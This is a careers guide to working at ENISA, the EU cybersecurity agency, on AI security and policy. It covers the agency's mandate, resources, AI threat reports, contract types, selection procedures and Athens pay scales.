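# ENISA and other EU agencies as employers for AI security and policy careers

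## EU agencies and ENISA: legal role, size and resources

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) is the EU's specialised body for the security of networks, software and digital services. It advises the EU institutions and the 27 member countries, drafts certification schemes for secure products, organises cybersecurity exercises and runs a few shared services, including a public database of software vulnerabilities. It is based in Athens and has somewhat more than a hundred staff. AI is one of many subjects it covers, but anyone who wants to work on the security of AI systems within the EU administration will probably look at ENISA first. The scope of such a job depends on the agency's founding law, which gives it an advisory role, and on its budget, which ENISA considers too small.

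### What a decentralised agency is

The European Commission, the EU's executive, works through departments called directorates-general, which have no separate legal existence. They act in the Commission's name, and the Commission can reorganise them at will. A decentralised agency is a separate legal person, set up for an indefinite period by its own founding regulation. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU (the ministers of the member countries) adopt that regulation, and only they can change the tasks in it.

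*ENISA*, a policy brief for the think tank interface (Rupp, 2025), describes the agency's relationship with the Commission as "partial autonomy". Each member country appoints one voting member to ENISA's management board, which adopts the budget and the yearly work programme. The Commission also has votes on the board and proposes the candidates for executive director. The board must consider the Commission's opinion before adopting the work programme. The Commission department responsible for ENISA is the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT).

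Each year, ENISA submits a budget estimate, the Commission drafts the EU budget, and Parliament and the Council settle the final figure within the current 2021–2027 spending ceilings. The executive director manages what the agency receives. The European Court of Auditors checks the accounts, and Parliament decides each year whether to approve how the agency spent the money.

For applicants, the most practical difference between ENISA and the Commission is how they hire. The Commission recruits most of its permanent officials through EU-wide competitions. ENISA publishes its own vacancies, runs its own selections and signs its own contracts, so candidates can apply without passing one of those competitions. An ENISA contract gives no right to a later post in the Commission.

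The EU founded ENISA in 2004 as the European Network and Information Security Agency, and kept the abbreviation when it changed the name. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 gave the agency a permanent mandate and its current tasks. ENISA moved its main operations to the Athens area that year and opened a Brussels office in April 2022. It kept some administrative staff and a data centre in Heraklion, on Crete, but the management board decided in 2024 to close that office by 30 June 2026. Applicants can therefore expect to work in Athens, or possibly Brussels.

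### Who decides what on AI

The AI Act is the EU's law on AI systems and on general-purpose AI models, which are large models that many products build on. The AI Office, part of the Commission's DG CONNECT, has supervised providers of these models and enforced the rules for them since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model, and the Commission can impose fines, but ENISA has none of these powers.

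Two other laws matter for ENISA's work on AI. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, including many products that contain AI. The NIS2 Directive obliges organisations in critical sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents. National authorities supervise compliance with both laws.

| Matter | Who decides | What ENISA does |
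| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose AI models (AI Act) | The Commission, through the AI Office | Advises on cybersecurity |
| High-risk AI systems (AI Act) | Mostly national market surveillance authorities | Advises on cybersecurity |
| Hardware and software (Cyber Resilience Act) | National market surveillance authorities | Builds and runs the platform on which manufacturers report exploited vulnerabilities |
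| Organisations in critical sectors (NIS2) | National authorities | Writes guidance, supports the authorities, runs the vulnerability database |
| Cybersecurity certification | The Commission adopts a scheme; national authorities and approved bodies issue certificates | Drafts the scheme and maintains it |

ENISA cannot fine an AI company, order a model or product off the market, inspect a hospital's network on its own authority, or put a certification scheme into force. Its executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, told the German newspaper Tagesspiegel in 2024 that ENISA is a technical agency that neither makes the decisions nor enforces them (quoted in Rupp).

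ENISA's advice can still influence legislation. While the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act in 2023, ENISA staff were in contact with the Commission every month about the Act's cybersecurity provisions and the agency's possible role alongside the AI Office. According to Rupp, ENISA devoted only 2.49 full-time equivalents (person-years of work) to policy development that year, across all the laws then under negotiation, down from 4.8 in 2022. A policy specialist who joins such a small team may well get broad responsibility early, but can expect others to make the decisions.

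ENISA's technical work on certification can raise political questions. The agency has worked for years on a certification scheme for cloud services, but governments disagreed over whether it should also serve foreign and security policy aims, and ENISA had no mechanism for resolving such a dispute. The Danish authorities proposed moving the political questions to a Council working party so that ENISA's experts could work on the technical ones. The scheme was still unfinished when ENISA drew up its plans for 2026.

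### How large an employer ENISA is

ENISA's programming document for 2026–2028 (ENISA, 2026) lists 118 staff in 2021 and 130 in 2024. Both figures exclude staff whom the Commission funds through contribution agreements, which are contracts to run a specific programme. They also appear to count authorised posts rather than people employed, since the Court of Auditors' figures, which Rupp uses, show 106 employees in 2021 and 113 in 2023. The Cyber Resilience Act added two posts in 2025. In 2023, ENISA ranked 23rd by staff and 25th by budget among the EU's 33 decentralised agencies.

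ENISA's budget for 2026 is about €26.9 million, less than 1% above 2025. The agency committed €26.7 million in 2025, or 99.96% of its available funds, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). ENISA had asked for €11.85 million more, an increase of about 44%. Roughly half of that was for the ordinary work programme, and the rest was for strengthening the agency's own cybersecurity and moving the data centre out of Heraklion.

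The activity report also gives a rough idea of how often jobs come up. At the end of 2025, ENISA had filled 98% of the posts in its establishment plan, the list of temporary-agent posts that the EU budget authorises. Twenty-one new staff joined during the year. Turnover rose from 4.49% to 6.42%, or about eight departures a year on a staff of this size, and the management board wants it back below 5%. Openings are therefore few, and many probably depend more on new tasks or outside money than on people leaving.

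ENISA estimates that it needs another 41 full-time equivalents over 2026–2028 to do everything in its mandate, which would add nearly a third to the 130. The managers of each activity listed their needs and the administration then checked them, so the estimate reflects what the agency would like as well as what it lacks. ENISA rates 27 of the positions as non-critical and expects to cover most of those needs by the end of 2028 by dropping tasks and changing existing job profiles. It rates 13 as highly critical and 2 as critical. (These add up to 42, presumably because of rounding.) The previous estimate, for 2023–2025, was almost the same at 41.5, but about half of it was critical or highly critical, so the gap has become less urgent by the agency's own assessment.

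New posts to meet the most urgent needs would go to situational awareness (tracking current threats and incidents), certification, and the security of products on the market. Without these posts, ENISA expects to cut back its work in these areas.

### Do the mandate and the resources match?

In a March 2025 brief, Rupp argues that ENISA's tasks grow with every new law while its requests for staff go largely unmet. For 2024 the agency asked for 17.5 more full-time equivalents and €8 million, and received neither. For 2025 it asked for six more and about €3 million. It got the two posts already promised under the Cyber Resilience Act, but not the budget increase it wanted. An evaluation in 2007, when ENISA had 56 staff, had already concluded that it should have at least 100, and the agency did not pass that number until 2021.

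Rupp's other main criticism concerns ENISA's role. The EU has set up new bodies whose work overlaps with ENISA's, such as the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre in Bucharest, which deals with research and skills, and a Cyber Situation and Analysis Centre inside DG CONNECT. She finds no clear principle behind the division of work among them. Some national governments would like more help from ENISA with incidents, while others would rather it did not talk directly to companies in their country.

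As she sees it, governments and EU institutions can either give ENISA the money and people its mandate requires or shrink the mandate to fit its resources, for instance by limiting it to policy implementation, capacity-building or certification, or by having ENISA serve only public authorities. She thinks either would be better than carrying on as before, and warns that money alone would not fix an unclear role. The Czech cybersecurity authority's reply to a 2023 Commission consultation gives that warning some support. It called ENISA's publications too long and too descriptive, and more staff might simply have produced more publications of that kind.

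Rupp notes that ENISA's activity report for 2023 put staff satisfaction below target and gave time management and stress as the main reasons. An applicant could reasonably ask about this at interview.

In January 2025, before the brief came out, ENISA began to change course by reorganising its operational side into eight units, one for each activity in its work programme. The units cover policy monitoring, critical sectors, capacity-building, operational cooperation, situational awareness, support services, certification, and market and product security. Median staffing per activity rose from just under 8 full-time equivalents to nearly 12, so teams can absorb urgent requests more easily. The group working on any given subject is usually still small.

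Between 2021 and 2024, ENISA also repurposed 20 internal posts, many of them from administration, giving priority to operational work. It now considers this source of staff exhausted. It may have to return some posts to administration, because the Court of Auditors found that it was breaking EU financial rules by letting workers outside its regular staff initiate payments and other financial transactions. Unless the Commission agrees to change the rules, regular staff will have to take over that work.

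ENISA then dropped tasks. Rupp compared its work programmes and found that the 2025 programme gave lower priority to emerging cybersecurity challenges, public outreach and education, and research needs, and moved some of the remaining outputs to other teams. The lower priority for emerging challenges matters to anyone hoping to do forward-looking research on AI. The agency has been moving staff towards implementing laws and handling incidents, so a candidate who can connect AI to either probably has a stronger case for being hired.

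The third part of ENISA's answer is outside funding. In 2023 and 2024 it signed contribution agreements with DG CONNECT that let it hire 13 contract agents, who are fixed-term staff outside the establishment plan. ENISA puts the total for its 2025 agreements at €28.1 million, more than its own budget for the year, though the money covers several years. The programming document lists €36 million over three years for one of these agreements alone, so the two figures were evidently calculated differently. That agreement pays for the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms on call to help after a serious incident.

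Most of this money goes through ENISA to contractors and creates few jobs inside the agency. It can also take staff away from other work. When ENISA launched an earlier support programme in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it received €15 million but no new posts, and had to redirect about ten full-time equivalents. The posts that the agreements create last as long as their programme, so applicants may want to ask which budget pays for a vacancy.

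### The proposed new Cybersecurity Act

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation, the "Cybersecurity Act 2", to replace the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. A second proposal would simplify the NIS2 Directive and align it with the new act, and a staff document accompanies both (European Commission, 2026). Under the Commission's plan, ENISA would issue early alerts about threats, work with Europol and national response teams to help companies recover from ransomware, and run a single entry point for incident reports. This is closer to Rupp's first option than to her second, provided that ENISA also gets the resources.

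Recent experience gives some reason for doubt on that point. Each EU proposal includes a financial statement listing the posts and money that the Commission considers necessary, and these have tended to be small. NIS2 brought ENISA five posts when the agency had asked for ten to twelve. The Cyber Resilience Act brought two, and the Cyber Solidarity Act, which created the reserve, brought none. Any resources the new act promises must also get through the yearly budget negotiations and, from 2028, fit under spending ceilings that the EU has yet to settle. In December 2024 the member countries called for "adequate resources" for ENISA while taking care not to prejudge those ceilings.

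As of December 2026, the 2019 act still sets ENISA's tasks, and it will do so until Parliament and Council have both adopted a replacement. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that on 21 October 2026 the member countries agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus, a separate but related proposal to simplify rules for data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. The single entry point depends on the Omnibus, but the Council's position on it does not settle ENISA's wider mandate or staffing. Someone who applies now should judge a vacancy by its current tasks and contract, and treat the Commission's proposed larger agency as a possibility.

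## AI security work at ENISA and what its jobs involve

ENISA began its work on AI in 2020 by asking how to protect AI systems from attack. By 2026, most of the work concerned attackers who use AI to find flaws in ordinary software, and defenders who need AI to keep up. Applicants who want to secure AI models can expect to do less of that than ENISA's early reports suggest, and much more work on software vulnerabilities.

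### The 2020 threat landscape

A threat landscape is a survey of what attackers could target in a field, how they might attack it and who they are likely to be. ENISA's first one for AI, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), covers three subjects. "Cybersecurity for AI" means protecting models, training data and the computers they run on. "AI to support cybersecurity" means tools such as automated malware analysis. "Malicious use of AI" includes AI-powered malware and the mass creation of fake social media accounts. Most of the report is about protecting AI itself, which ENISA had chosen as one of its first areas of work.

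ENISA's report divides an AI project into 12 stages, which include defining a business goal, collecting and cleaning data, training and tuning a model, and deploying and maintaining it. It lists the assets (anything worth protecting), the people who might attack them and the threats. Two annexes map the assets and threats to the stages, so a reader can look up a stage such as model training and see what is at risk.

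Two ENISA staff members, Apostolos Malatras and Georgia Dede, edited the report. They worked with 15 outside experts from the German and Dutch cybersecurity authorities, Italy's data protection authority, several universities, the think tank now called interface, and companies such as Airbus and Mastercard. Six other bodies, including two Commission departments and Europol, took part as observers. Much of the editors' job was presumably getting these people to agree on a common vocabulary.

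Data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, illustrates the method. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag fraudulent payments and retrains it every month on payments that customers have confirmed as genuine or reported as fraud. A criminal gang opens a few hundred accounts, makes small payments in an unusual pattern and confirms them all as genuine. After some months the model treats the pattern as safe, and the gang uses the same pattern to move stolen money.

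An analyst would start with the asset, the labelled payment data. The bad labels enter when the bank collects the data, corrupt the model when the bank retrains it, and show up only after deployment, if at all. The threat is poisoning by organised criminals who need only ordinary customer accounts, and it harms the model's integrity rather than its confidentiality. The bank could record where each label came from, limit the influence of new accounts, test every retrained model on a fixed set of cases that its own staff have checked, and keep the previous version as a backup.

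An ENISA officer would write the page of guidance for banks and the authorities that supervise them on which safeguard belongs at which stage, rather than put the safeguards in place at the bank. Before publication, the officer would also have to settle objections, perhaps from a bank that thinks the safeguards cost too much and a national authority that thinks they are too weak.

### The reports of 2021 and 2023

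The 2020 report mapped threats, but ENISA still had to say more about how to address them. In December 2021 it published *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*. According to ENISA's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, the agency identified the 40 most commonly used algorithms through desk research and interviews with its working group. It then linked the threats to particular weaknesses in the algorithms, and the weaknesses to security controls. ENISA also raised the problem of choosing controls without making the system perform worse. The bank would face this problem too, since a model that gives less weight to data from new accounts is slower to learn how honest new customers behave.

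ENISA's *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, published in March 2023, examined how far existing technical standards cover these risks. It concluded that general standards for information security and quality management, such as ISO/IEC 27001, already reduce many of them, provided there is guidance on applying the standards to AI. It found a gap in tracing data and model components through their life cycle. The bank would need such tracing to work out which labels came from the gang.

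ENISA published its framework for good practice in June 2023. It has three layers. An organisation first secures its ordinary IT systems, then adds measures specific to AI, and then adds measures specific to its sector, such as health or energy. Much of the work of securing an AI system is therefore ordinary security work, which helps applicants who know how to protect a network but have never trained a model.

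### ENISA's response to frontier AI

A July 2026 note on frontier AI (the most advanced models) shows the change of subject. ENISA (2026) warns that these models can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks so quickly that attackers may strike before a fix exists. It expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months. Several of the figures on the speed of attacks come from research by security companies, which have some interest in alarming figures.

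One company told ENISA in its consultations that it was dealing with about 80 CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for known vulnerabilities, in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. The number then reached about 500 a day once the company used tools built on frontier AI. This is a single unnamed company, but the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, also closed their vulnerability disclosure programme in January 2026 because they could not keep up with the reports. Many of those reports were poor. Industry has since told ENISA that report quality has risen a lot, so maintainers now face many real flaws and can't solve the problem by filtering out bad reports.

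Finding flaws has become easy, but checking them, deciding which to fix first and installing the fixes is slow. In many organisations a committee must approve each change to an important system, which can take far longer than an attack. ENISA thinks that some critical service providers may have to let software install fixes without waiting for approval, though it acknowledges that a bad update could then take a service down. ENISA may also need more capacity of its own to handle a large wave of new vulnerabilities.

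### The Commission's Action Plan

On 7 July 2026 the Commission adopted the plan that now sets much of ENISA's agenda on AI. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns the agency these tasks:

| Task | ENISA's part | Due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blueprint for European access to restricted frontier models | Works on it with the Commission, which leads | Q4 2026 |
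| Secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence | Builds it with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service | Q4 2026 |
| Guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI safely in security work | Leads | From Q3 2026 |
| Vulnerability handling at AI speed | Adapts the EU vulnerability database and the reporting platform for manufacturers | From Q3 2026 |
| Pilot campaign to secure critical open-source software | Leads | Q4 2026 |
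| Competition to develop AI that helps repair vulnerabilities | Supports the Commission | Q4 2026 |
| Update of the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework | Adds AI skills to the job profiles | No date given |

The blueprint is a response to AI companies releasing their most capable models only to selected organisations, for fear of misuse. The European Commission objects that these companies, most of them outside Europe, often don't explain how they choose. The blueprint is meant to set out which European authorities, infrastructure operators and security firms should qualify, what security conditions they must meet, and what the EU would do if a company or a foreign government cut off access. It puts no new obligations on the companies, so its effect will depend largely on whether they find it useful.

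For the open-source pilot, ENISA will list components that critical infrastructure relies on. It will then match the volunteers and small teams who maintain them with sponsors such as governments, manufacturers and infrastructure operators. A sponsor might lend skilled staff or give the maintainers access to AI models and tools. Participation is voluntary.

ENISA's July note counts as an early piece of the guidance, although the agency finished it in June and described it as an initial set of recommendations that it would later align with the plan. The blueprint had apparently not appeared by early December 2026. The testing platform and the open-source pilot have the same end-of-year deadline. Anyone interviewing in early 2027 may want to check which of the three exist by then, since a late project could well mean work for new staff.

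### Testing for defence and evaluating for the AI Act

Testers use ENISA's platform to find out whether a model is good at a particular defensive task. For example, an electricity company might run a model in a simulated copy of its control network to see whether it finds intruders and whether its repairs break anything. This testing is easy to confuse with the evaluation of models under the AI Act, and the difference matters a lot to job applicants.

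Evaluation for the AI Act covers the risks from the model itself and how well the provider has reduced them. An evaluator might measure how much the same model helps someone attack a power grid, then try to get around its safeguards. The European Commission says the two kinds of work need different skills and resources.

ENISA has no leading role in the evaluations. The Commission plans to launch a call for a separate EU evaluation capacity, due in 2027, which would act as an independent evaluator and support the AI Office. A researcher whose main skill is measuring dangerous capabilities would probably do better to look there or at the AI Office.

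### AI in the November 2026 report

ENISA reports on the state of cybersecurity in the EU every two years, and published the latest edition on 10 November 2026. The agency rated the threat level as "substantial". *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that this means serious disruption of important organisations is a realistic possibility. Member countries scored an average of 71.53 out of 100 for cybersecurity maturity and resources.

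ENISA found that criminals mostly use AI to improve methods they already had. *European cyber security watchdog* (Kitson, 2026) lists more convincing phishing messages, fake audio and video, deceptive websites, and faster discovery of vulnerabilities and development of malware. Ideologically motivated activists were behind most of the incidents, often flooding websites with traffic, and generally did little damage. These findings are less dramatic than the July note, perhaps because the November report looks back over 2025 and 2026, whereas the note prepares defenders for what the newest models might soon make possible.

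ENISA recommends strictly enforcing existing laws, strengthening emergency response, protecting critical infrastructure, reducing supply chain risks, and improving education and skills. These are general cybersecurity measures, and frontier AI is mainly a reason to carry them out faster. EconoTimes reported that the executive director mainly asked for faster information sharing.

### What the jobs involve

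ENISA's vacancy notices are similarly broad. In its January 2026 call for cybersecurity officers, AI is one of seven work areas, so a successful candidate can't count on working mainly on AI. *Senior Cybersecurity Expert*, an ENISA notice that closed to applications on 12 October 2026, advertises a post in the Policy Monitoring and Analyses Unit in Athens. AI appears in neither the job title nor the unit's name. Judging by the unit's name, the work is probably closer to assessing how EU laws and national capabilities are developing than to attacking or defending models.

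ENISA has about 10 full-time equivalents for all its work on market, technology and product security, and AI is only a part of that. So few people there, if any, are likely to work only on the security of AI.

The version history of the July note shows roughly how such work proceeds. ENISA had an internal draft on 4 May 2026. Four days later it sent the text to two networks, one of national incident response teams and one of national authorities that manage large cyber crises. Staff incorporated the networks' comments until 11 June, discussed the text with the management board around 17 June and made the last edits on 18 and 19 June. The consultation took nearly six weeks, so an officer on a project like this needs to be patient with other people's corrections as well as write quickly.

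Some of the work is more operational. Staff have to run the vulnerability database and the platform for manufacturers' reports, and will have to decide who gets access to the testing platform. Others collect and analyse incident data. ENISA (2026) made limited use of AI to collect and process data for its general threat landscape of September 2026, and experts checked all the results.

### What a security engineer and an AI policy analyst would bring

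A security engineer working on the access blueprint would know what conditions to set for an organisation that wants access to a powerful model, such as how it should store its access keys, which activity it should log and how it should separate the model from its live systems. But they may never have read the AI Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the blueprint is supposed to support, or had to write criteria that 27 governments can accept.

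An AI policy analyst would be stronger on the code and on the governments, but might struggle to judge whether a company's security reasons for refusing access are sound. The analyst would be weaker still on vulnerability handling. Someone who has never managed live systems could easily recommend that hospitals install every fix within a day, without realizing that a fix can stop a scanner from working or that 500 more fixes may arrive the next day.

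Engineers probably have an advantage over analysts, because ENISA advertises for cybersecurity experts and treats AI as part of their field. They can strengthen an application with written work that non-specialists can use, such as public guidance or a contribution to a technical standard. Analysts would benefit from learning how organisations handle vulnerabilities in practice, including how they rank flaws by likelihood of exploitation. Some time with a national incident response team would help them more than another paper on AI governance. A policy background in cybersecurity law or product regulation fits ENISA's current tasks better than one in AI alignment or model evaluation.

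### How the work differs from the AI Office and from industry

AI Office staff deal with a small number of companies and can use the office's legal powers to examine a single model closely. ENISA's officers write for thousands of organisations that mostly use software made by others, and they have to rely on persuasion. Someone who wants to influence how a leading AI company manages the risks of its next model is closer to that work at the AI Office, while ENISA suits someone more interested in whether a regional hospital or water company can withstand attacks that use such a model.

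The security team at an AI company has a narrower task than ENISA, protecting that company's models, code and customers. Its members can read the logs and perhaps fix a weakness the same day they find it. ENISA staff see problems across all of Europe, but they usually learn of them second-hand, as with the company that described its 500 vulnerabilities a day, and others fix them. Even on the testing platform, participants will use their own access keys and tools and remain responsible for their methods, while ENISA combines the results. An engineer who would miss hands-on work could ask at interview how much of the testing ENISA's own staff will do.

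## How to get a job at ENISA: contracts, requirements, selection and pay

ENISA hires people on several kinds of contract, and the kind of contract largely determines the pay and how long the job can last. At the end of 2025, the agency had 82 temporary agents, 45 contract agents and 12 seconded national experts, according to its *2025 Consolidated Annual Activity Report* (2026). It also takes trainees.

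### The four routes

| Route | Who may apply | Length and renewal | Who pays | Usual experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary agent (AD grades) | EU and EFTA nationals with a degree | Four years, renewable | ENISA | Rises with the grade, to 15 years at AD12 |
| Contract agent (group IV) | EU and EFTA nationals with a degree or, in some calls, an alternative | Four years, usually renewable for four more, then indefinite | ENISA, sometimes with Commission programme money | No set number of years for graduates |
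| Seconded national expert | Mostly staff of national authorities | Usually up to two years, extendable to about four | The home employer pays the salary; the agency usually adds an allowance | Usually three years or more |
| Trainee | Mostly recent graduates | Usually six to twelve months | ENISA pays a grant | Little or none |

EFTA here means Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The last two rows give the usual terms at EU agencies, but individual calls can differ. Contract lengths also vary between agencies. For example, Eurojust's *Vacancies* page says contracts are usually five years for temporary agents and three for contract agents.

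At ENISA, it is worth checking which contract a job title comes with. A "cybersecurity expert" normally joins as a temporary agent at grade AD6, while a "cybersecurity officer" is normally a contract agent on lower pay, though the two may well do similar work. In *Lead Cybersecurity Digital Trust Expert* (2026), a notice for a senior post at AD12, ENISA asked for 15 years of relevant experience, ten of them in management.

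Contract agents whose posts depend on a contribution agreement have weaker terms. In its main 2026 call, ENISA described these contracts as non-renewable and lasting at most four years. ENISA's *Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2026) lists 18 such planned posts for each of 2026 and 2027 but gives no number for 2028.

ENISA runs its own selections and, where it can, also recruits through the European Personnel Selection Office's central EU competitions. Having passed one of these competitions may help an applicant.

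### Who could apply to one real call

For example, ENISA used its *Call for Expression of Interest for Contract Agents FGIV Cybersecurity Officers* (2026), reference ENISA-CA-FGIV-2026-03, to build a reserve list of people to work in any of its units. The agency can hire from this list as posts come up. It signed the notice on 29 January 2026 and closed applications on 2 March.

Candidates had to meet all of these conditions by the closing date:

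- citizenship of an EU or EFTA country
- completed university studies of at least three years, or an accepted alternative
- one official EU language at level C1 (advanced) and a second at B2 (upper intermediate), in speaking, writing, reading and listening alike
- full rights as a citizen, completion of any compulsory military service, character references and physical fitness for the job

British nationals can apply only if they also hold an EU nationality, such as Irish. UK degrees awarded up to the end of 2020 count without formal recognition, but an official body in an EU country must recognise later UK degrees and degrees from other countries outside the EU.

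ENISA accepted two alternatives to a degree. One was professional training of an equivalent level, such as the CISSP security certificate, plus at least three years of relevant experience, but only "where justified in the interest of the service". The other was proven knowledge and skills that match a profile in the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework, ENISA's catalogue of cybersecurity roles.

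Suppose a Portuguese penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses) left university early but has a CISSP certificate and six years of work experience. She could have qualified for this call, but not for ENISA's *Call for Expression of Interest for Contract Agents FGIV* (2026), which sought threat and vulnerability analysts, closed a month later and required a degree. Although the two jobs overlap a good deal, their eligibility rules differ, so candidates without a degree should check the rules of every call.

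She would also need better English than the language rule requires. Portuguese at C1 and English at B2 would make her eligible, but ENISA works in English and listed C1 English among the skills it would assess.

### From the application form to the interview

Candidates apply in English through ENISA's online system and don't attach diplomas or references at this stage. The selection board scores them only on the application form and their answers to a set of screening questions, so anything they leave out doesn't count, even well-known work.

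ENISA asks applicants for concrete results and actions. The penetration tester would do better to describe one test, what she found and what the client changed afterwards than to claim "extensive experience in security testing". She doesn't need to claim every skill in the notice, because ENISA said it did not expect anyone to have them all.

ENISA wanted intermediate technical competence in cybersecurity, but only foundation level in policy advice, communication, data analysis and building networks. This is consistent with the advantage that engineers have over policy analysts at the agency. It would therefore help a policy analyst to include some evidence of technical competence on the application form.

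The executive director appoints the selection board, and ENISA publishes the members' names. For its *Call for expression of interest (various IT profiles)*, which ran at the same time, ENISA named five members and nine alternates. ENISA disqualifies candidates who contact a board member, even indirectly. European cybersecurity is a small field, and an applicant may well know someone on the board, so it is safest to ask questions before applying or through the recruitment mailbox.

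Before seeing any applications, the board members set the marking scheme, the test and interview questions, the pass marks and the maximum size of the reserve list. They then invite the highest-scoring applicants to a written test or assignment and an interview. Both may take place online and are in English, though native English speakers may get some interview questions in their second EU language. Candidates invited to interview must send proof of their degrees and work experience, and the board can still disqualify them if these documents don't match their application form.

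For this call, ENISA planned the tests and interviews for the second quarter of 2026 and warned candidates that the process could be slow.

Rejected candidates have ten calendar days to request feedback, an internal review, or both. ENISA can take 15 working days to answer a feedback request, by which time the deadline for a review has passed, so it is safer for anyone who suspects a mistake to send both requests at once. A review can correct a breach of the rules, such as ENISA overlooking a valid degree, but it won't change the board's opinion of a candidate's experience or test answers. If the review finds a breach, the candidate re-enters the selection at the stage where they left it. Candidates can also file a formal complaint with the executive director and, if that fails, appeal to the EU's General Court.

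### From the reserve list to a contract

Being on the reserve list does not guarantee a job offer. The list for this call is valid until 31 December 2029, and a candidate could stay on it until then without hearing anything. It is alphabetical and unranked. When a post opens, ENISA looks for a candidate with a suitable profile and may hold a second interview about that particular job.

Other EU agencies and institutions can ask ENISA for the CVs of people on the list. ENISA contacts the candidates first, and those who are interested send an updated CV. A candidate can therefore get a job at an agency they never applied to. It still makes sense to keep applying elsewhere.

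The executive director makes the final choice. The person chosen declares any conflicts of interest, has a compulsory medical examination, and provides original or certified documents and a certificate of good conduct no more than three months old. The contract starts with nine months of probation.

Some posts also require security clearance at the EU's SECRET level. Only the employer can start the procedure, so candidates can't get clearance in advance. ENISA may end the contract if the result is negative. Someone leaving a permanent job should ask whether the post needs clearance and whether they can wait for the result before resigning.

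In 2025 ENISA took between 14 and 200 days to get from a vacancy notice to an offer, well within its target of a median below 300. The fastest cases presumably came from existing candidate lists. When staff resigned, ENISA refilled their posts within two months. Candidates turned down six of the 31 offers it made that year, which suggests that people who pass the selection often have other options or find the terms less attractive once they see them in detail.

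### What the jobs pay in Athens

The *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) gives the current pay scales, which apply from 1 July 2025 until the EU publishes the 2026 update. The table shows monthly pay at the first step of two grades, calculated for a single person without children who has moved to Greece for the job. The grades are the lowest entry grade for contract agents in group IV and, for temporary agents, AD8, the grade of the senior expert post that ENISA advertised until October 2026.

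| Monthly amount, rounded (€) | Contract agent, group IV, grade 13 | Temporary agent, AD8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic salary | 4,449 | 8,911 |
| Expatriation allowance | +715 | +1,426 |
| Pension contribution, 14.1% of basic salary | −627 | −1,257 |
| Subtotal | 4,537 | 9,081 |
| Subtotal × 0.87, the coefficient for Greece | **3,947** | **7,900** |
| Same calculation without the expatriation allowance | 3,325 | 6,660 |

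These figures are before EU tax and insurance contributions. The EU taxes its staff at source, at rates that rise in bands from 8% to 45%, and staff pay no national income tax on their salary. The AD8 agent therefore pays a larger share of their salary in tax than the contract agent. Net pay also depends on family circumstances, so a candidate with an offer can ask ENISA for a net figure.

The expatriation allowance is 16% of the total of basic salary and some family allowances, with a minimum of €714.89. For the contract agent, 16% would be €711.89, so the minimum applies. Broadly, the allowance goes to people who are not nationals of the country where they work and were not already living there. Most Greek staff in Athens don't get it, and Greeks held 58 of ENISA's 127 temporary and contract posts at the end of 2025.

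The coefficient adjusts pay to local living costs, with Brussels as the base of 100, and applies after the deductions. The same contract agent in ENISA's Brussels office would get the full €4,537 before tax and insurance, about €590 a month more, but would also pay Brussels prices. That office has room for only 13 or 14 people. Some coefficients have changed since the scales were published. Romania's was 72.9 in July 2025, but the *correction coefficient* page on euemployment.eu lists 75.5 for Bucharest after a 2026 interim update. Candidates should check the latest value for Athens too.

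Parents receive €527 a month for each dependent child and up to about €358 for education costs. The household allowance starts at €241. The coefficient also reduces these amounts.

Union Syndicale (2026), a trade union for EU staff, expects the 2026 pay update to raise salaries by more than 3%, backdated to 1 July. The pension contribution rose from 13.1% to 14.1% on the same date, which offsets part of the gain.

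Many contract agents start above grade 13. ENISA places new group IV staff in grade 13, 14 or 16 depending on their years of experience, with basic salaries of €4,449, €5,034 and €6,445. Only five of its 38 group IV agents were in grade 13 at the end of 2025. Even a new contract agent in grade 16 earns less than a cybersecurity expert who starts as a temporary agent at AD6, who earns €6,961.

### Conditions and prospects

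ENISA says its pay is less competitive than in the private sector or in the richer member countries. But it still raised the share of establishment plan posts it had filled from 87% in 2022 to 98% in 2024. The agency mainly credits its telework policy, which lets most experts work away from their place of assignment more than half the time if they can be available within an agreed period. It also set up a reserve list of cybersecurity experts in 2024, which probably helped too.

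For someone with a family in Lisbon or Warsaw, this flexibility could matter more than several hundred euros a month. But it depends on a policy that the management board can change and on how soon the team wants its people on site, so both are worth asking about before accepting an offer. Athens also has no European School, the type of school that the EU supports for the children of its staff, which may matter to candidates who plan to move with their families.

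ENISA reports 7.4% turnover in 2025 among people on contribution agreements, only one percentage point more than among regular staff, whose contracts are much more secure.

Promotion at ENISA is slower than the EU norm. Over the past five years, staff promoted from AD6 had waited 4.0 years on average and those promoted from AD7 had waited 4.3, compared with the Commission's reference figure of 2.8 years for both grades. The averages cover only a handful of people a year, but a candidate who accepts a low entry grade in the hope of a quick promotion may be disappointed. Documenting every relevant year of experience on the application form is a better approach, because this determines a contract agent's starting grade.

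### How to prepare

Applicants can start with the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework, which describes 12 roles, including penetration tester, risk manager and a combined legal, policy and compliance officer, and lists the tasks, skills and knowledge for each. They can find the closest profile, look for gaps in their skills and use the framework's vocabulary on the application form. This matters most for people without a degree, who may have to show that they fit a profile to be eligible.

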